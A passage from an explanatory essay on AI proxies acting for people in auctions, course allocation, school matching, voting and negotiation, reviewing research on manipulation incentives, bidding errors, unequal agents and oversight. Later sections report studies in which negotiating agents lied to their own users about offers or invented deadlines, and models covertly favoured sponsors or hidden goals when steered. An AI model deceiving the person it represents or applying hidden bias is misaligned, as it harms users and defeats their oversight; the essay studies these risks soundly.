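Della Penna's solution, settlement factorization, separates these steps. The system first turns each report into a fixed record of claims and sources, and the decision may draw on all the records. But it pays each adviser based on an evaluation that their own report can affect only by changing the decision. The evaluation could use hidden tests, a later audit or other people's reports. The model writes its public explanation last, from the settled record.

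The paper also works out how much leakage honesty can survive:

reward for honesty > stake in the decision + 2 × L × ε

The left side is how much more honest advice earns on average than the best dishonest alternative, in a system with no leakage. L is the most that a payment can vary with the evaluation, and ε is the most that an adviser's wording can shift the probability of any evaluation result. Suppose payments vary by up to $100, honest advice earns $20 more, and wording can shift the probabilities by 5 percentage points. Leakage can then reduce the $20 advantage by up to $10, half from steering the evaluation and half from pandering to an evaluator that is already biased. Advisers therefore stay honest if their stake in the decision is less than the remaining $10.

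Higher payments help against a stake in the decision but not against leakage. Doubling every payment raises the stake that can be tolerated from $10 to $20. But if wording could shift the probabilities by more than 10 points, the condition would fail at any level of payment, because the reward and the leakage would grow together. The organiser can reduce leakage by sometimes evaluating an adviser without using their report. Doing this half the time halves the leakage.

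Another of Della Penna's results poses a problem for self-resolution, which needs overlapping information to work. In a standard model of such information, the reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as the overlap grows if payments depend only on the shared decision.

These results concern advice, which can be checked against later events, whereas no audit can establish what the espresso machine is worth to Ana. The separation still applies to her case. Vickrey-style payments are safe from manipulation because each person's price depends only on other people's reports. If a model reads all the descriptions together and sets all the prices, Ana's text could affect her own price, as Kira's statement did when the typical value came from both bidders. Setting each person's price in a separate run, without that person's text, would prevent this.

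### Are profitable lies hard to find in ordinary language?

A natural defence of free text is that profitable lies, even if they exist, may be too hard to find. Kira can calculate which entry on a numerical form serves her best, but nobody can calculate how a language model will interpret a paragraph.

This defence fails in Kira's case because she doesn't need to find the best lie. Whatever the rival bids, any report between 7 and 10 is at least as good for her as 7, and every claim from 10 to 16 produces such a report. She only has to know that the proxy underrates people like her. Adding some enthusiasm to her description would probably be enough, and it could hurt her only if she overdid it.

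The defence is stronger when a lie has to be precise. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reviews a similar argument about elections. Under some voting rules, finding a false ballot that helps the voter can be a very hard computing problem. But such results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the election, and when there are only a few options a program can try every ballot. The paper also cites a study that trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods with limited information. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count, a points system, fairly easily and had more trouble with instant-runoff voting, so complexity seems to slow manipulation without preventing it.

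People can also ask a language model to help word their descriptions, since one model can be good at writing for another, as Claude was for GPT-5.4 in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Someone who can run the proxy privately can compare its reports for several descriptions. In a strategyproof mechanism, this does no harm if people can already correct their reports, because no other report would serve them better than the true one. Under other rules, private runs protect honest participants but also help manipulators.

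Hard-to-find lies could also be worse for fairness than easy ones, since only people with the skill or tools to find them would benefit. Opacity doesn't reassure honest people either, because they can't check that honesty is their best strategy.

### Proxies that bid the wrong amount

A proxy can bid badly even when given a person's exact value for an item. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave language models values from $0 to $49 and had them compete in groups of three in second-price auctions. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $0.50 below its value, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B $5.30. They chose these older models because newer ones make too few mistakes to show what helps reduce them.

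The models wrote a short plan before each bid. They often planned to bid a little below the value to keep a profit margin, even in auctions where winners don't pay their own bids and underbidding makes no sense. GPT-4o planned to underbid in 60 to 68 percent of cases, whether winners paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. In second-price auctions it bid about 88 percent of the value. Someone who knew this would benefit from overstating their value by about 14 percent, so a proxy's bad bidding creates the same incentive to misreport as a bad estimate does.

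With an ascending clock, where bidders only decide at each price whether to stay in, the average shortfall fell to between $0.10 and $1.20. Economists call this design obviously strategyproof because, at any point where a bidder could depart from the right strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. If the price is below your value, leaving earns nothing, and staying can't lose you money as long as you leave before the price exceeds your value. With a sealed bid, you have to think through what would happen for every bid the others might make.

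Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bid and changed only the text around it. The table shows how far bids were from the true value on average, in either direction.

| Text added to the auction's rules | Error without it ($) | Error with it ($) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the bid wins and if it loses | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
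| Consider what the others will bid | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| Act as a risk-averse person | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The last row matters for anyone who writes a proxy's instructions. A person might sensibly tell a proxy to be careful with their money, and the proxy may then bid less than the item is worth to them and lose auctions it should have won. In a second-price auction, the lower bid offers no protection, because a winner who bids the true value never pays more than that value.

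The evidence for the two helpful texts is moderate. Both effects are statistically significant when tested as planned, but not in a stricter test that treats each of the four models as a single observation.

Newer models can have a different weakness, which is sensitivity to how the rules are worded. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their exact values, and so did Claude Sonnet 5 under the standard wording. When the researchers used an equally correct wording that described a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In 145 plans, it derived the best strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. GPT-5 was unaffected. A capable model can therefore bid perfectly in one company's auction and badly in another's because the companies word the same rules differently.

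A proxy's explanation is a poor guide to whether it understands the auction. The text about winning and paying improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written with it repeated the point. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that discussed the worst case from 2 to 43 percent but hardly changed the bids. The amounts in the plans matched the actual bids almost exactly, so participants are better off checking the amounts than the reasoning.

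For a strategyproof auction, the safest design uses the model only to estimate the value, then has ordinary code submit that estimate unchanged as the bid. Letting the model choose the bid can only add errors.

### Honest and dishonest rankings in matching markets

Many school systems use deferred acceptance. Students apply to schools in the order they ranked them, and each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected students apply to their next choice. A rejection doesn't reduce their chances elsewhere, so they do best by ranking schools honestly. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the prompt stated the student's true ranking, but the four older models still put 4.2 percent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Telling the models that rejections only redirect an application cut this to 0.2 percent, while asking them to think one step ahead raised it to 7.8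 percent.

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in five mechanisms. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, mechanism, preferences and setting, with five applicants and five places in each market. Every applicant knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy to find as possible.

Three of the mechanisms are strategyproof: deferred acceptance, random serial dictatorship and top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools. The Boston mechanism is not strategyproof, because its acceptances are final immediately. If a student is rejected by a popular school, their second choice may already be full, so they can sometimes do better by ranking a safer school first. The fifth mechanism, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, finds applicants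 who held a place only temporarily but caused someone else's rejection, removes those claims and runs the procedure again. This gives applicants better places, but they can occasionally gain by lying.

| Mechanism | Strategyproof | Honest rankings by models | Honest rankings by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
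| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | by far the lowest | widespread misreporting |

The human figures come from earlier experiments, and people and models received the same instructions only in the two versions of deferred acceptance. In those versions, the models were much more honest than people, which suggests that a proxy could protect its participant from the common mistake of misreporting preferences.

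The advantage may not extend to unfamiliar rules. The models sometimes named the mechanism or its best strategy when the prompt had not, so they were probably recalling textbook knowledge. Top trading cycles is just as safe for honest applicants, but Gemini misreported preferences more often under it than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 reported preferences less honestly when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, even though the rules and preferences were the same.

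Comparing the two mechanisms that are not strategyproof also tests whether it helps to make profitable lies hard to find. Under the Boston mechanism, where such lies are fairly obvious, the models lied often and frequently got a better place. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where a profitable lie depends on a long chain of rejections, they lied less and often ended up worse off. This supports the argument that complexity protects against manipulation, though only for these models. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning switched off, and a model with more time to think might find the profitable lies.

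When applicants gain by misreporting their preferences, much of the harm falls on other applicants. Hoshino and colleagues cite earlier work showing that honest families do worse than strategic ones under the Boston mechanism. That gap would probably widen if some families had strategic proxies and others filled in the form themselves. Schools that use proxies therefore have a stronger reason to choose a strategyproof mechanism than schools that deal only with people.

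### False ballots

For voting, however, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that with three or more possible winners, every rule that involves no chance and is not a dictatorship sometimes rewards voters for misstating their preferences.

For example, in a Borda count with four options, each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. Hana ranks a park first, then a library, a market and a car park. Ivo and Jo agree with her except that they put the library above the park.

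| | Park | Library | Market | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote honestly | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Hana moves the library to last place | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Hana's false ballot makes the park win, although two of the three voters prefer the library. A proxy that aims to get her the best result would submit that ballot.

The trick is less attractive when every proxy uses it. Suppose a fourth voter shares Hana's preferences, so the group is evenly split, and each proxy puts the rival option last. The park and the library get 6 points each, the car park gets 4 and the market wins with 8, although every voter considers it third best. Proxies that run on the same model could easily all rank the rival last in the same situation.

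Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether language models find such ballots. It contains 600 small elections under five rules: Borda, instant-runoff, approval voting, plurality and a method based on pairwise majorities. The model sees its assigned preferences and all the other ballots. A program then tries every ballot the model could have cast (24 rankings in Hana's case) and identifies those that would have improved the result. Researchers can then distinguish a model that votes honestly from one that tries to manipulate the result but miscalculates, and from one that casts a false ballot when no lie could help.

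The plan calls for four models and four kinds of instruction, including strategic and civic ones, totaling 9,600 responses. The paper gives reference results for the exact program but none for language models, so we don't yet know how often they would manipulate a vote in this test. But any proxy that can run code could do the same search as the program if it knew or could guess the other ballots. If ballots are kept secret until the vote closes, a proxy can't be certain that a false ballot will help, and in a large electorate a single false ballot rarely changes the result.

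### Influence from outside

Someone who is not a participant at all may also want to change what a proxy reports. Sellers write the catalogue that a bidder's proxy reads, teachers write course descriptions, and the authors of proposals describe them to voters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, found that the way a provider described a software tool could sway a language model's choice among tools with similar functions. They did not test auctions or votes, but proxies there also choose between options on the basis of text from interested parties. (The company that supplies the proxy could tilt its choices without touching the descriptions.)

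A flattering description of an item can raise the price in an auction without changing who wins. Suppose the description adds 1 to every proxy's estimate in a second-price auction, so that bids of 10 and 8 become 11 and 9. The same person wins but pays the seller 9 instead of 8. Because the winner is the same, an organiser would have to compare the bids with and without the description to detect the effect.

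The most direct way to limit this influence is to establish what the participant wants before the proxy reads anything about the options. The proxy could ask a student how much she cares about topics, class times and workload, and ordinary code could then score the courses from a catalogue with fixed fields, so a teacher's wording could not change her priorities. But the catalogue may have no field for something she cares about, which is also the weakness of Wharton's form.

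If the proxy has to read free text, the system can isolate that step. Della Penna describes security designs in which a separate model processes untrusted text and has no control over what the system does next. Text in a course description then can't act as an instruction to the proxy. Exaggerated claims can still influence the choice, because the proxy is supposed to consider the description and isolation doesn't check whether it is true. The organiser would have to verify important facts such as price, condition and class times.

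A participant's approval is a weaker safeguard, because a description that changes the proxy's report may also persuade the participant. Running the proxy twice, once with the full descriptions and once with only the verified facts, would help more. If the two reports differed, the participant could see which claims caused the difference and decide whether to believe them.

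## Who supplies, instructs and checks the proxy

Whoever controls a proxy decides whether it gets such protections. That could be the organisation that runs the mechanism, a company that sells proxies, or the participant.

Mia, the student from the earlier four-course example, values Finance at 85, Marketing at 70, Negotiation at 50 and Statistics at 40. She can afford any two except Finance with Marketing, so her best schedule is Finance and Negotiation, worth 135. Suppose her description mentions that she has hospital treatment on Thursdays and would rather avoid a particular professor.

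### Three ways to supply a proxy

| | The school supplies every proxy | A company sells proxies | Each student runs her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read Mia's description | The school and its software supplier | The company | Mia, and any company whose servers run the model |
| Who can change the model | The school and its supplier | The company | Mia can switch models and rewrite the instructions, but the developer controls the training |
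| Whose interests may bias the report | The school's | The company's and its advertisers' | The developer's |
| Is quality equal? | Same model for everyone, but not the same accuracy | Depends on what students pay | Depends on money, equipment and skill |

Suppose the school supplies the proxies and has empty seats in Statistics, so an administrator adds 15 points to every student's value for that course. Statistics is now worth 55 in Mia's report, more than Negotiation. She gets Finance and Statistics, worth 125 to her, and would have trouble noticing the change because the schedule is still good. The administrator may see the bonus as helpful guidance.

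In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues call a proxy that the platform lends to its users a "bowling-shoe" agent. It is easy to use and has access to the platform's data, but the platform can steer it and it doesn't work anywhere else. This arrangement comes closest to giving everyone an equally good proxy, though one model can still predict some students' preferences more accurately than others', as it did with the Brazilian volunteers' policy choices.

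Suppose a company sells the proxies, and a consultancy that recruits marketing graduates pays it to promote Marketing. If the company adds 20 points to Marketing, the course scores 90 and Finance scores 85, so Mia gets Marketing and Negotiation, worth 120. Shahidi and colleagues expect some providers to offer agents that are free and funded by advertising, and others to charge more for better versions, so the weakest proxies might also be the ones that carry advertising.

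A company with many clients could also manipulate the prices in Course Match. One student's report hardly moves them, but reports for half the school can. For example, the company could understate its clients' interest in Finance to make the course cheaper for those who still get it. This would leave students who use another proxy worse off.

Mia could instead run her own proxy and write its instructions. Few people will build their own model, so hers would still come from a company. *The Coasean Singularity?* therefore groups bought and self-run proxies together as "bring-your-own" agents. *AI Agents are not ready* lists trainers, hosts, developers and tool providers alongside users as shaping an agent's behaviour, and concludes that its loyalty has no single source. Still, neither the school nor a seller of course proxies could add points to Mia's values without her knowledge. The main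 drawback is that the result depends on her skill and what she can afford.

A school could combine these arrangements by offering a standard proxy and also accepting reports from any other proxy. Wharton's form would make this fairly easy, since any program can fill in course values and adjustments. Students could then stop using a proxy they distrust and still take part in the system.

### Hidden interests and private descriptions

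Advertising in AI assistants already exists. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show advertisements below its answers to users of its free and Go plans, while Anthropic has promised to keep advertising out of Claude. Users can see an advertisement below an answer, but they would not see a proxy add 20 points to a course.

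Models do seem to apply that kind of hidden bias when prompted. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently steered them towards it. The paper also tested four requests that users could add. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. But a user needs a conversation in which to make such a request, and Mia can't question a report that her proxy submits without showing it to her.

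The effect of a hidden goal also depends on the model. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had five models choose working hours for simulated workers, with a score for each option. When told to serve the worker, the models picked the highest-scoring option in every run. When given a conflicting goal, Claude mostly kept to that option, GLM mostly moved to lower incomes and GPT-mini mostly moved to higher ones. Someone who saw only the chosen incomes could not have told which choices served the workers, just as a list of course assignments wouldn't reveal the points added for Statistics.

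Descriptions raise a privacy problem too, because the facts that explain a person's choices are often the most sensitive ones. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK create agents to represent their views on household energy. Some wanted to include health conditions, political affiliations or a history of homelessness, even after Fell reminded them that such information was sensitive. One man worried that an agent without information about his health problem might suggest turning down his heating.

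Mia's school needs only low values for schedules with Thursday classes, so it doesn't have to know about the hospital. The proxy could therefore run outside the school's systems, pass on only the values and delete the text afterwards. But without the text, neither Mia nor an auditor could later check how the proxy arrived at those values. Keeping an encrypted copy that only Mia can unlock might be a better compromise.

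In an auction, secrecy also affects the price. If the café's owner supplied Ana's proxy and could see that the machine and electric grinder are worth $380 to her, he could set a minimum price of $375. Without that minimum, the Vickrey-style rule would have charged her $310.

Proxies that bargain can give away such limits themselves. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that models have learned to help whoever they are talking to, which is the wrong habit when they are talking to the other side. Training can reduce the leaks, but *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) cites evidence that models which leak less also refuse more often to share things they should. A proxy that only fills in a form avoids this problem because it talks only to its own user.

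### Unequal proxies in a real market

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes that arise because people have better or worse AI agents, or none. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured one such difference with real goods. For a week in December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let Claude buy and sell belongings on their behalf.

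Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how it should negotiate. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which also had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel. The people they represented could not step in or approve anything.

Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants rated the results of all four before they learned which one was real. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The participants then met to hand over the goods.

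| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a difference of $2.50 is considerable. In one case, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and agreed to $35 after a buyer bargained.

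Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

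The evidence that people can't tell the difference is weaker than it may seem. With only 28 people, the test would have missed a moderate preference for Opus. The fairness scale may also have hidden some differences, because if its two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, Opus's advantages in the two roles would have cancelled out in the average. On the other hand, participants could compare the results of all four markets side by side, whereas somebody in a real market would see only one.

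The price estimates cover only completed sales, so part of the gap could come from Opus agents finding better trading partners. The participants were volunteers from the developer's staff trading with colleagues, and the developer sells both models. The result is still plausible, but a test run by outsiders, with strangers trading for larger sums, would be more convincing.

Project Deal also used free bargaining, without a central mechanism. When an Opus seller gets $2.68 more, the buyer pays $2.68 more, so one person's better agent costs someone else money. In Course Match, Mia's proxy doesn't bargain with anyone. If it misreads her preferences and gets her Marketing and Statistics, she loses 25 points, but no other student's proxy wins those points from her. An organiser who worries about unequal proxies therefore has a good reason to prefer a central mechanism to bargaining, as long as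 no single company reports for a large share of the participants.

One participant found out at the handover that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had matched his taste exactly but had no information about what he owned.

### Who writes the instructions

Some of the Anthropic employees told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice, but these instructions made no clear difference. Sellers with aggressive agents received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after Anthropic accounted for those prices. Buyers with aggressive agents didn't pay less. Participants chose their own styles, though, so the comparison is between different kinds of people with different things to sell.

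Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy a similar car for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over the $4,000 difference. Each participant wrote one set for a buyer and another for a seller. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and they earned a larger bonus the more money their agents won.

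Everyone therefore had the same goal, and differences in taste should not have affected the results. Yet outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no information about these traits. A numerical representation of the instructions' wording explained 63 percent. A better model made little difference. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality.

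In Project Deal, the model mattered and people's instructions didn't, while Imas and colleagues found the reverse. The way people gave their instructions may explain part of this difference. Imas and colleagues' participants had to write a complete strategy, so differences in their skill could have a large effect. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone and turned the answers into instructions, so a person who writes poor prompts could still end up with a good one. Neither experiment tested this explanation. A direct test would interview some people and have others write their instructions from scratch, then compare how much the results vary within each group.

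If the explanation is right, Mia's school could make the proxies more equal by interviewing every student in the same way, even if students bring their own models. Asking students to make a few well-chosen comparisons would also help, since this requires no skill in writing prompts. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two past choices were as useful as a written prompt.

### Can people tell whether a proxy represents them?

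Participants in Ellis and Huang's study often misjudged which agent would serve them better. Fell's study of energy agents suggests that helping to build an agent may make this harder to judge.

Fell's 12 participants first filled in a survey about their values, home and household, and GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description. Participants corrected and added to their descriptions in an interview scheduled for an hour. They then answered three questions about energy policy and compared their answers with the agent's. If the two differed too much, Fell updated the description and tried again. Later, participants and agents separately answered a survey about new situations.

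Ten of the 12 users strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but the separate answers of users and agents did not always match. Some agents took the same side as their user throughout, and at least one was almost always on the opposite side. The agents gave strong answers more often than their users and never chose "neither", which users sometimes did. One question asked about slowing down electric-car charging when renewable power was scarce. Every agent that took the opposite side from its user on this question supported the idea. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents relied on general principles, while their users thought about needing the car in an emergency.

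Fell calls co-design an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. Participants saw only a few tests of the agent, and these usually ended well because the participants had just corrected it. People also tend to accept flattering general statements as descriptions of themselves, and to value things they helped to make. Participants sometimes shifted their own views towards the agent's. One man had favoured a discount tariff to encourage poorer households to use power at certain times. His agent pointed out that some of them would find this hard, and he concluded that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

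The study had 12 participants and no repeated questions, so it can't show how common such errors are, and Fell doesn't claim that it does. Many participants had no settled view on energy tariffs, so a different answer in the second survey isn't always an error by the agent. The agents also resembled each other much more than their users did, which is harder to dismiss. No participant could have noticed this, because each saw only one agent.

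Mia could test her own proxy more strictly by answering ten new comparisons before seeing its answers, but ten are too few to tell her much. A proxy that is right 72 percent of the time, like the one in the course-assignment simulations, has a 44 percent chance of matching at least eight of her answers. One that is right only 59 percent of the time, roughly the point at which using the proxy stopped being worthwhile, has a 15 percent chance. To tell them apart, she would need to answer dozens of comparisons, which is the work the proxy was supposed to save her.

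The school is in a much better position to check the proxy. If 200 students answered ten comparisons each, the school could estimate the proxy's average accuracy to within two or three percentage points and see whether its errors tend to favour certain courses.

### Safeguards and the work they give back

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists four things people need to supervise an AI agent: knowledge of what it can do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and time to step in. The research institute warns that current systems often rely on users for safety without giving them these things. The possible safeguards for Mia's proxy differ in how much work they hand back to her.

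The proxy could show her the values it has inferred. With four courses, she would quickly notice that it had wrongly ranked Statistics above Negotiation, and correct it. With 25, she would have to check every entry on a form that Budish and Kessler's students left mostly empty. A list of her ten highest-scoring schedules would be easier to judge, especially if the proxy marked which values she had stated and which it had guessed. She should pick her favourite before seeing the proxy's ranking, so that it doesn't influence her.

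Confirming only the decisive choices takes less effort. At the prices in the example, the choice between Negotiation and Statistics determines her schedule, so the school could ask her about only that. But prices depend on everyone's reports. If Negotiation's price rose from 0.3 to 0.5, she couldn't afford it together with Finance, which costs 0.6 of her budget of 1, and her answer would no longer matter. The school could use last year's prices to guess which choices will matter, or calculate provisional prices and then ask the students whose schedules are in doubt.

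Asking for approval can also go wrong if the person has to rely on the proxy's own account. In 11,200 negotiations with eight models, *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could consult a simulated user with agents that had only written information about the user's preferences. Consulting the user raised that side's payout by 13.7 percent on average. But in 14.3 percent of games the agent misbehaved towards its own user, for instance by reporting an offer of $52 instead of the real $48, or by inventing a deadline. That rate depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol classified the transcripts.

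Users who took part only in an opening conversation gained 7.0 percent, about half as much. Users who answered everything with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing, and the misbehaviour continued. A student who clicks "approve" without reading would probably get the same result.

Consulting the user may also help less in allocation than these averages suggest. It helped most when the agents bargained over a single price or split a sum of money. It made no significant difference in the two games where they divided a mixed set of items, which are the closest to choosing courses. In any case, the school's own system should show Mia the schedule and the prices, so that a false summary from her proxy can't mislead her.

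Correcting a proxy works best when the change is general. Fell's agents kept supporting a special energy tariff for poorer households until one participant's description said that they preferred other kinds of help. In the later survey, that participant's agent opposed a proposal that included such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about the proposal. Similarly, if Mia's proxy underrates Negotiation, she should find out why before she adds a sentence praising it. Otherwise the proxy may start choosing Negotiation over courses she likes more.

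If Mia withdraws the proxy's report, she has to fill in the whole form herself. She can withdraw it only if she finds out about the problem before the deadline. After the deadline, removing her report would change the prices for everyone else, so the school would have to keep the assignment and let her exchange her courses for any remaining seats.

An audit requires the least from Mia. To look for a hidden bonus, an auditor can submit a description like hers, then resubmit it with the names of Negotiation and Statistics swapped. An unbiased proxy would put the preferred course 10 points ahead both times. If the school adds 15 points for Statistics, the preferred course is 5 points behind in the first test and 25 ahead in the second. The bonus is half the 30-point difference between the two results.

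The test uses invented descriptions, so it reveals nothing about real students. The auditor must make sure to test the same model and instructions that the school uses on the day, and the test won't find a mistake that affects only Mia. It therefore makes sense to have an auditor look for bias and to ask students only about the few choices that decide their own schedules.

### Who answers for a proxy's bid

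United States law already addresses whether a proxy can make a binding contract. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets programs form a contract with each other even if no person reviewed the terms. On this question, Anthropic therefore goes too far when it writes that "policy and legal frameworks" for AI models that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

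If Ana authorises a proxy to bid in the café sale, she will normally have to pay. It is less clear what happens if she sets a limit of $400 and the proxy bids $450. The uniform act lets individuals undo a mistake they made when dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct it. That gives auction organisers a reason to include a confirmation step, but the rule was not written for mistakes that a person's own proxy makes.

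A human agent owes the client a duty of loyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American common law that courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the program can't owe such a duty. The company behind the program may owe one, depending on its contract with the user and how a court sees their relationship. Consumer law offers some protection in the United States and Europe. A company that promises to act only for students while taking a recruiter's money would risk a case for deceptive practices, though a company that made no such promise would be harder to pursue.

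European Union member states must allow people to make contracts electronically, but national law determines when a program's bid counts as its user's. Shahidi and colleagues describe liability for agents as contested. The person who delegated the decision could have to pay for a harmful mistake if they were careless, or the firm that built or deployed the agent could have to pay whether or not it was at fault. They regard the EU's 2024 product liability directive as the most advanced attempt to resolve this, because it extends no-fault liability to software and its updates.

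The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. An overpriced espresso machine or a worse course schedule would not support a claim under it, so Ana or Mia would have to rely on national contract and consumer law.
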